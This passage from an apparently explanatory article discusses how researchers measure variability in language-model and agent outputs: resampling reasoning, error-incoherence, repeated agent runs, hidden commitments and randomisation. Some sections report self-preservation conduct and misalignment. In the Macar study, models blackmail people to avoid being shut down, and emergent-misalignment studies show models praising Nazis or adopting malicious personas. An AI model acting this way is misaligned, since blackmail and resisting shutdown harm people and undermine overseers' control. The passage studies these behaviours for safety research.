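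importance = Σ p′(a) ln [p′(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a with the original sentence and p′(a) is its probability with a different one. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

In this simple version, a deleted sentence's idea can still affect the outcome, because the model often writes the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore search the new text for the closest match to the deleted sentence, resample from there if the match is close enough, and repeat until the idea is gone. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. A stricter importance score uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

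Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. Their stricter importance score was close to zero, between 0.001 and 0.003. For two outcomes near an even split, that is a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Two sets of 100 continuations from the same even split would score about 0.01 on average by chance, so these effects are too small to detect for any single sentence. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence.

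Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are rationalisations more than causes of the blackmail. They call this a null finding and rightly do not treat it as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation matters inside the models.

First, all the starting transcripts ended in blackmail, so they can't show how often the models blackmail anyone, or whether a sentence about survival would lead to blackmail in a transcript that would otherwise have ended without it. If blackmail was already very likely by the time the model mentioned survival, removing the sentence could hardly change the outcome.

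A second complication is that the prompt tells the model to analyse what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Deleting a sentence about survival removes the model's restatement of that concern but leaves the instruction and the emails about the wipe in place. The concern could therefore matter a great deal even if deleting the sentence has little effect. Changing the prompt so that Alex faces no shutdown would test the effect of the concern itself.

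The same study shows why it is better to let the model write the replacement text. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other transcripts usually had little effect. When the researchers instead sampled candidates from the model at that point and chose one that expressed the same kind of thought, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. Inserting a sentence the model would be unlikely to write takes the text outside the model's usual range, so the model's response is little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary runs.

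### Studying many transcripts lightly

An analyst can also spread the continuations over many transcripts. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B deciding whether to interview a job candidate. They chose eight résumés on which its answers varied, with yes rates averaging 46%, and generated 500 reasoning transcripts for each version of the candidate's name. They continued each transcript only once from each sentence, then averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. They did not select transcripts by their final decision, so this design avoids the selection problem in the blackmail study.

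Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among those that most often moved the decision towards no. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a no 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the decision. Ranking sentences by their correlation with the decision would have put it near the top.

The model also tended to use different sentences for different names. The difference in a sentence's frequency between Black female and White male names had a correlation of 0.25 with the sentence's effect, so sentences that helped a candidate were somewhat more common for one group than the other. Race and gender can still alter the probabilities of the sentences that lead to a decision, even though the reasoning almost never mentions them.

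### Moving hinted reasoning to an unhinted prompt

Macar and colleagues used a related method to find out how a hint affects reasoning that never mentions it. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, with or without a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked a transcript that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

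They then copied the first sentence of that reasoning into the prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hint could now affect the answer only through the reasoning it had helped produce. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider.

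Some of that rise would occur without any hint. Every transcript ended in the hinted answer, so that answer's probability had to approach 1 by the last sentence. Resampling unhinted transcripts that happened to reach the same wrong answer would be a good control. If their curves looked the same, the gradual rise would reflect how the model reaches wrong answers in general. Another of the study's results is less affected by this problem. Across the full collection of transcripts, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

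### Separating consistent errors from inconsistent ones

If long outputs have many forks, one would expect errors on long tasks to differ from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent in this way. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose average answer is right but whose individual answers vary around it.

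The coding tasks give the simplest illustration. A software test counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. For a test that the code passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p):

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
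| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

For a single test, the share is therefore the chance of passing. Over a set of tests, it is the chance that a test the model failed once would pass on another run, so a high share means that retries often succeed.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks covered science and general knowledge, software repair, and questions about safety-related behaviour. When they grouped questions by how long the models reasoned on average, variance made up a larger share of the error in the groups with longer reasoning. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged, as theory predicts, but an agent can't average irreversible actions such as sending an email.

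The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on the easier general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues call the overall relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

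The source of the variance differs between these experiments. On the science and general-knowledge questions, each set of 30 answers came from ten prompts with different sets of worked examples, sampled three times each. The variance therefore combines decoding noise with the effect of changing the prompt. A model whose answer depended only on the set of examples would have no decoding noise but could still have a high variance share. Applying the subtraction described earlier to the three samples per prompt would separate the two parts.

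The variance on the safety questions and software tasks comes from rerunning the same prompt. The small networks used greedy decoding from 4,096 starting positions, so their variance comes entirely from the inputs. The similar results across tasks are good evidence that outcomes become less consistent on longer problems, but not all of them show that decoding noise grows.

### Objections to the measure

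Critics point out that a share does not measure how much error there is. In the table above, tests with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same variance, but their shares are 90% and 10%. A model can therefore become "more incoherent" while both its bias and its variance fall, as long as bias falls faster. Hägele and colleagues accept this and explain in their blog post that they wanted to know what errors look like, not how often they occur. That is a legitimate question, but a rising share does not mean that a model is becoming more erratic overall.

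Another objection is that models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty may explain the link between length and variance share. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Instructing a model to think for longer had a smaller effect, slightly reducing the share for most models.

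This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency. On some questions, only one answer may have a short plausible argument, while several have long ones. The longer samples would then contain a wider range of answers because of the question itself. The causation may also run the other way, since a model that starts with a poor idea may need more text to recover from it. An analyst could rule out the effect of a bad start by resampling from a fixed opening and limiting or extending the remaining reasoning.

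The most basic dispute is about the word "incoherence". By this measure, a broken model that always outputs the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. A skilled rock-paper-scissors player, who randomises to win, might look very incoherent even though every move serves one goal. The researchers have since adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence" and acknowledge in their blog post that the method needs a well-defined correct answer, which hidden or open-ended goals do not have.

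The name matters because the paper draws conclusions about AI risk. Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics reply that a model with a hidden goal might behave well in every test and so add nothing to the measured error. The researchers answer that such a model would count as biased because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true if the measurements include situations in which the model acts on its goal, but benchmark questions probably don't. The correlation with reasoning length is well supported, but the inference to future systems with hidden goals is much weaker.

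### Repeated runs of agents

Agent benchmarks commonly report a single run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested how reliable that is by running three models on 500 software repair tasks, with two versions of the surrounding agent software and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of the same combination.

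In one set-up, setting the temperature to zero changed DeepSWE-preview's policy without making its score steadier. The average success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, but the standard deviation between runs stayed at 1.0 point. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the researchers calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% probability requires nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement requires 36.

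An overall score can look steady while results on individual tasks vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on a coding benchmark and got an average score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Yet half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

 

Other agents show the same pattern. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in a benchmark of ordinary computer work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 87 tasks. The table shows how often each agent's results varied:

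| Agent | Runs per task | Always succeeds | Sometimes succeeds | Never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, coding | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| DeepSWE-preview, software repairs | 5 | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-5 agent, computer work | 10 | about 36% | about 42% | about 22% |
| Claude Sonnet agent | 5 | 14% | 14% | 72% |

The rows show that tasks differ greatly in how predictable they are. DeepSWE-preview's average success rate in this set-up was 34.4%. If every task had that probability of success, the agent would succeed five times out of five on only 0.5% of tasks and at least once on 88%. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, so many tasks must have probabilities near 0 or 1. The rows aren't a ranking, because they cover different tasks and more runs give each task more chances to land in the middle column.

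A few runs can't show with much confidence that an agent will always fail a task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another, while the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. The paper suggests that Doubao's failure is deterministic, but an agent with a 30% chance of success would also fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

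Averages can mislead when a run's result depends on one discovery. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve scientific machine-learning systems. Gains from routine engineering were similar across runs. On one problem, however, a large gain depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective. The agent found this change in only two of the four runs, so the average gain on that problem is not typical of either group of runs.

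### Where the variation between agent runs comes from

An agent's result depends on more than the model and the sampler. Web pages load at different speeds, tools return different results, and the grader may be another language model. With w standing for everything the outside world returns during the run, the earlier formula becomes:

y = F(x, θ, λ, u, e, w)

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three open models at temperature zero to remove sampling randomness, using batch-invariant routines that also remove most rounding differences. Results still varied between runs. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of single attempts but completed only 18.0% of tasks in all three attempts. If the decoding was as deterministic as intended, the remaining variation must have come from the computer environment. Small changes there can affect results. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen,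 the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Unclear instructions also contribute to variation between runs. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grader would check, the GPT-5 agent's rate of succeeding in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. An ambiguous instruction may lead the policy to split its probability evenly between two reasonable readings, only one of which the grader accepts. The sampler then picks the reading, but the even split comes from how the policy responds to the prompt. Rewording the instruction can reduce this variation without changing the sampler.

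The grader's own randomness is easier to isolate, because an analyst can grade the same finished runs several times. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did this for two models and found standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Complete reruns of agents based on the same two models had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. With only three repeats of each, these estimates are too rough to establish which source of variation is larger, but the grader's variation is clearly too large to ignore.

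Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested an agent that had to find and operate specialised scientific models. They varied five features of its set-up, including the information it received, its time limit and its underlying model, and ran each combination five times. In 42% of cases, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, differences between set-ups explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same set-up explained the other 53.9%.

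A single run therefore has a reliability of 0.461 for telling set-ups apart. Averaging five runs raises it to 5 × 0.461 / (1 + 4 × 0.461) = 0.81, which fits the researchers' advice to use about five. But reliability depends on how much the set-ups differ, and here some agents received a full recipe for the task while others received almost nothing. Telling apart two similar set-ups would take more runs.

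Rerunning an agent on a different date can add another source of variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the Sonnet agent's results varied on 25.3% of the 87 tasks in one round of testing. In a separate round with the same configuration, they varied on 46.0% of 50 tasks drawn from that set. Unless those 50 were unusually unstable, something other than the sampler probably differed between the rounds.

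Analysts must also decide what counts as the same behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency separately for an agent's results, its actions and the resources it uses. For example, two runs may both fix a bug, one by editing a single line and the other by rewriting a file. A user who only needs the program to work can treat these as the same behaviour and the difference as noise, but an auditor checking whether the agent stays within its permissions needs to compare the actions.

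Repeating one task can't show whether an agent approaches other tasks in the same way. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that consistency within a task is distinct from consistency across tasks, and that an agent can behave consistently on each task without following a common strategy across them. For example, an agent might check its work in every run of one task and skip the check in every run of another.

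## What a stable split between answers can mean

Suppose an analyst asks a model whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and the model says yes with a probability of 0.7 under every reasonable wording. Sampling noise and sensitivity to wording can't explain this figure, so it reflects a stable tendency. But a policy could produce this split for very different reasons.

The model might be nearly indifferent, or unsure what a ban would do, and lean slightly towards yes. It might be reproducing a split in its training data, where about 70% of the people who discuss such bans support them. It might adopt a character with firm views in each run, such as an environmentalist in 70% of runs and a shopkeeper in the other 30%. Or it might be randomising deliberately, like someone who settles a close question with a weighted coin.

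If every answer comes from a fresh conversation, all of these possibilities produce the same data: independent answers, 70% of them yes. A million more answers would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

The type of question is only weak evidence of what a split means. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave unstable answers when asked repeatedly to predict the emoji for a tweet, but consistent answers on a mathematical reasoning task. This difference could reflect uncertainty, or it could reflect the reproduction of human disagreement, since people would choose different emojis too.

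The idea that models reproduce human divisions is most natural for pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the text such a model learns to predict as a mixture over possible speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

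Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next thing someone says, and z is the speaker's state, including beliefs and goals. Under this formula, "how people divide" and "several characters" are the same explanation for a single answer. They differ only over several answers, which may all come from one speaker or each from a different one.

Kang and colleagues argue that training as an assistant largely replaces this mixture with a single voice. In their tests, human-written replies were about as predictable to pretrained models as the models' own replies, while assistant models' own replies were far more predictable to them than human ones. Misaki and Akiba (2025) also report, in *String Seed of Thought*, that Meister and colleagues found that models asked to reproduce opinion survey results often failed to match the human split. A 70% yes rate that matches one survey question is therefore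 weak evidence, and a match across many questions would be much stronger.

### Two questions in one conversation

Suppose the analyst also asks whether the city should raise parking charges, and the model again says yes 70% of the time. If both questions appear in the same conversation, the pairs of answers can help to separate the explanations:

| | Both yes | One of each | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|
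| Independent answers | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Two characters with fixed views, in 70% and 30% of runs | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Two equally common characters, with yes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The general formula for a mixture of characters is:

P(both yes) = Σ w × a × b, summed over the characters

where w is how often a character appears, and a and b are its yes probabilities on the two questions. In the last row this gives 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53.

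Characters with fixed views would be easy to detect, because if the answers were independent, ten conversations would all produce matching pairs only 0.4% of the time. Characters that only lean one way are much harder to detect. The correlation between the answers in the last row is 0.19, so an analyst would need roughly 220 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Both questions have to be in the same conversation because separate conversations use fresh random draws, which make the answers independent whatever the explanation. A model that concludes in its reasoning that traffic damages health may say yes to both the ban and the parking charges because one argument supports both. Questions that only a shared outlook would connect, such as car bans and school uniforms, are therefore a better test for characters. Independent answers don't rule out characters entirely, since the characters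 might agree on these two questions and differ on others.

### Where a character could be stored

Before the model samples its first token, all runs with the same prompt have the same internal state, apart from small hardware rounding differences. The network stores intermediate results as it processes a conversation, but Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that these are a deterministic function of the text and the weights. Sampling affects them only through the tokens it adds to the text.

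The character can differ between runs only through text the sampler has already produced. So if "Yes" is the first token of the reply about car bans, an earlier adoption of the environmentalist character in that run can't explain it. When the parking question arrives, the earlier "Yes" or "No" is the only difference between the runs, so a second "Yes" may just follow from consistency with the first.

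The same holds for details that a model invents about a character. Kang and colleagues note that two runs from the same short description of a person can give that person conflicting traits. To keep the traits from one run, an analyst must add them to the text for later questions, because neither the original description nor the network's processing of it contains them.

The joint distribution of answers alone can't distinguish a character chosen at the start from consistency that builds up along the way. For example, an urn holds seven balls marked yes and three marked no, and each time someone draws a ball, they return it with another of the same kind. The first yes makes the second more likely, so the chance of two yeses is 7/10 × 8/11, or 51%. A second process draws a hidden yes probability once, from a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3, then answers every question independently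 with that probability. Every sequence of answers has the same probability under both processes.

This is an instance of de Finetti's theorem, which *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies to language models. If the order of the answers in an endless sequence doesn't affect its probability, the sequence is equivalent to a mixture of independent ones. Real conversations may well depend on order, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. When it does apply, we can't tell from a table of joint answers whether there was a hidden choice at the start. But we know from how a language model works that no random choice comes before the first token.

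### Twenty questions and the branching test

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes/no questions. Shanahan et al. argue that the chatbot produces each answer to fit the ones before it, without picking an object and keeping it in mind as a person would.

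Shanahan and colleagues suggest a simple check using the game of twenty questions. The user gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the reply several times. If the replies name different objects that all fit the earlier answers, the model can't have settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues see a chatbot's character in the same way. The conversation so far fits many characters, and each new piece of text narrows the range.

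This is a branching test, which resamples a conversation from a chosen point. With the car-ban model, an analyst would check whether the continuations express one outlook or several. Different outlooks would show that the text had not yet fixed a character. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model that names a piano every time may have written "piano" in hidden reasoning, or it may give "piano" a very high probability after those answers.

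In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on four open-weight models. Each hosted 50 games of Hangman, in which the host chooses a secret word and the player guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the other five, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five words fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four.

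The models passed 2% to 12% of games when they had only the visible conversation, and 82% to 98% when the researchers also kept their private reasoning from turn to turn. This is good evidence that the models had failed because they had nowhere to write the word down. Keeping the reasoning helped less in a game where the model played a patient with a secret illness. One model passed only 16% of those games even with its reasoning, so having somewhere to store a secret doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

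Shanahan and colleagues anticipated this exception, noting that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue or in code. *Lying to Win* (2026) uses a version of twenty questions in which the model must state its selected object every turn, so any commitment is in the text. Some current services also keep reasoning between turns. Two runs can therefore look identical to the user but already differ in their hidden text, so an analyst testing for characters needs to know whether the model has any.

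Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used answer probabilities to test whether models had made a hidden choice. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model had chosen a number, its probabilities of answering yes would add up to 1 across the ten numbers. For most models the total was close to zero, because they nearly always said no.

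A total of 1 is necessary for a hidden choice but doesn't prove that there was one. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this was probably a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

Contradictions between answers are also less informative than they seem. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o had to answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, and it contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. When the researchers told it the object and gave it the correct rankings of size, weight and other properties, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had a cause other than the lack of a chosen object.

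Perfect consistency doesn't show that there was a secret either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a game in which a player guesses a five-digit number and the host says how many digits are right. The host gave an average of 5.92 answers before the player won, both when it had a fixed number and answered honestly and when it had no number and drew each answer at random, in the right proportions, from those still possible. But in all five of their real games against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026, the assistant contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed it, the assistant said that only two digits were in the right place.

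### Do separate runs hold different values?

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, used a standard psychological questionnaire to look for coherent characters. Its 57 items measure 19 values, three items each. People who care a lot about helping others tend to care less about dominating them, and correlations like this arrange the values in a circle. The researchers gave each of six models all 57 items in one session, repeated this 300 times for each type of prompt, and measured how far the models' correlations were from the human circle, where zero would be a perfect match.

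At a temperature of 0.7, the plain questionnaire gave misfits between 0.44 and 0.88. Prompting the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", lowered the misfits to between 0.10 and 0.22. Naming one value also raised the scores of related values and lowered those of opposing ones.

The results under the plain prompt are evidence against the idea that each run adopts a coherent, humanlike character. A model could have consistent characters whose values don't follow the human pattern, but Rozen and colleagues also found that, with this prompt, models either hardly varied between runs or gave conflicting answers to items about the same value. A consistent character of any kind should not give such conflicting answers.

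The better fit with named values shows that a few words are enough to make a long series of answers consistent with one another. In each run, the model answered all the items in one session, so its early answers could have a similar effect on the later ones. The better fit doesn't show that one prompt produces many characters, because the runs with named values had different prompts. The models are now dated, and current ones may behave differently.

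### When a model misbehaves some of the time

The idea that a model can have several characters has become prominent in research on emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training models to write insecure code also made them behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The models do this only in some runs, and one possible explanation is that a malicious character takes over in those runs.

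In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. They then sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions at temperature 1. Fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned under the standard prompts, but the rate was 25.0% when they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code. They suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which cues in the prompt can bring out.

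The prompt caused the jump from 0.4% to 25.0%, but this doesn't explain why only a quarter of the answers are misaligned when the cue is present. The average alone doesn't show the reason, because it would also be 25% if two of the eight questions always got misaligned answers and the other six never did. The average also covers several separately trained copies of the model, which can differ. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rates for six models trained on insecure code ran from 1.75% to 5.25%, although the uncertainty around each was wide enough that the true rates might all be the same.

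Even if one copy of a model gave bad answers to a question in 25% of runs, that wouldn't show that a malicious character was present in a quarter of them. An analyst could ask two such questions in one conversation and check whether both answers are bad more often than the 6% expected if they were independent. A higher rate wouldn't be proof of a malicious character either, because the first bad answer might have led to the second.

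Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, provide some evidence that a model's answers can still vary when the prompt fixes the character. They told models to play each of 100 personas and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each at a temperature of 0.1. The original GPT-4o never gave ratings four or more points apart for the same persona and statement. After training on secure code it did so for 2 of the 3,000 combinations, and after training on insecure code it did so for 109.

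The prompt asked for the rating first, so no earlier text in the reply could have set up different characters, and ratings at opposite ends of the scale must have come from the same set of probabilities. Those ratings must also have had similar probabilities at temperature 1. If one rating appears once in ten answers and another nine times at temperature 0.1, the odds law gives them probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.55 at temperature 1, assuming they are the only two options.

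A model can also introduce a character in its reasoning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes OpenAI reasoning models that were rewarded for bad answers in training and then sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT" before replying. An analyst who can read and edit the reasoning can remove the reference and see whether the answer changes.

It isn't clear that a misaligned model has one coherent character to adopt. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A test that required both harmful behaviour and a misaligned self-description would detect a malicious character in the first group but miss it in the second.

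### Models that randomise on purpose

Deliberate randomising is sometimes sensible, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any predictable pattern. But models are often bad at it. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) quotes a model's reasoning as it tries to choose a random number from 1 to 100. The reasoning covers song lyrics, page numbers and the time of day before settling on 43. It reads like an effort to be random, but only repeated runs could show whether the choice varies.

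Misaki and Akiba asked five models to choose heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, in ten sets of 100 answers. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, in thousandths, to measure how far the answers were from that target, with zero being a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 117.28 in every set, exactly the score for answering tails every time. The other models scored between 70 and 111, while a random-number generator scored about 2.

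The researchers then told the models to write a random string first and use it to choose the answer. A model might add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by ten and use the remainder. GPT-4o's score fell to 9.59, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 69.58 to 1.51, about as good as the random-number generator. In rock-paper-scissors, the method let DeepSeek-R1 roughly break even against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, while it did worse when simply told to choose randomly.

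A 70/30 split on the car-ban question is therefore unlikely to come from the model deliberately randomizing with those weights, unless it has written out a procedure for doing so. These models are from 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 result on random numbers described earlier suggests that the weakness persists.

When the procedure is written out, the analyst can also test the explanation. Answers resampled from a point before the random string should split 70/30, while nearly all of those resampled from after it should agree. A run that invents a character in its reasoning could show the same pattern, so the analyst should also replace the string with another and check that the answer changes as the arithmetic requires. Another test is to lower the temperature, which would push a one-token 70/30 choice further towards yes but should leave a split produced by a random string close to 70/30, as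 long as the strings still vary enough from run to run.
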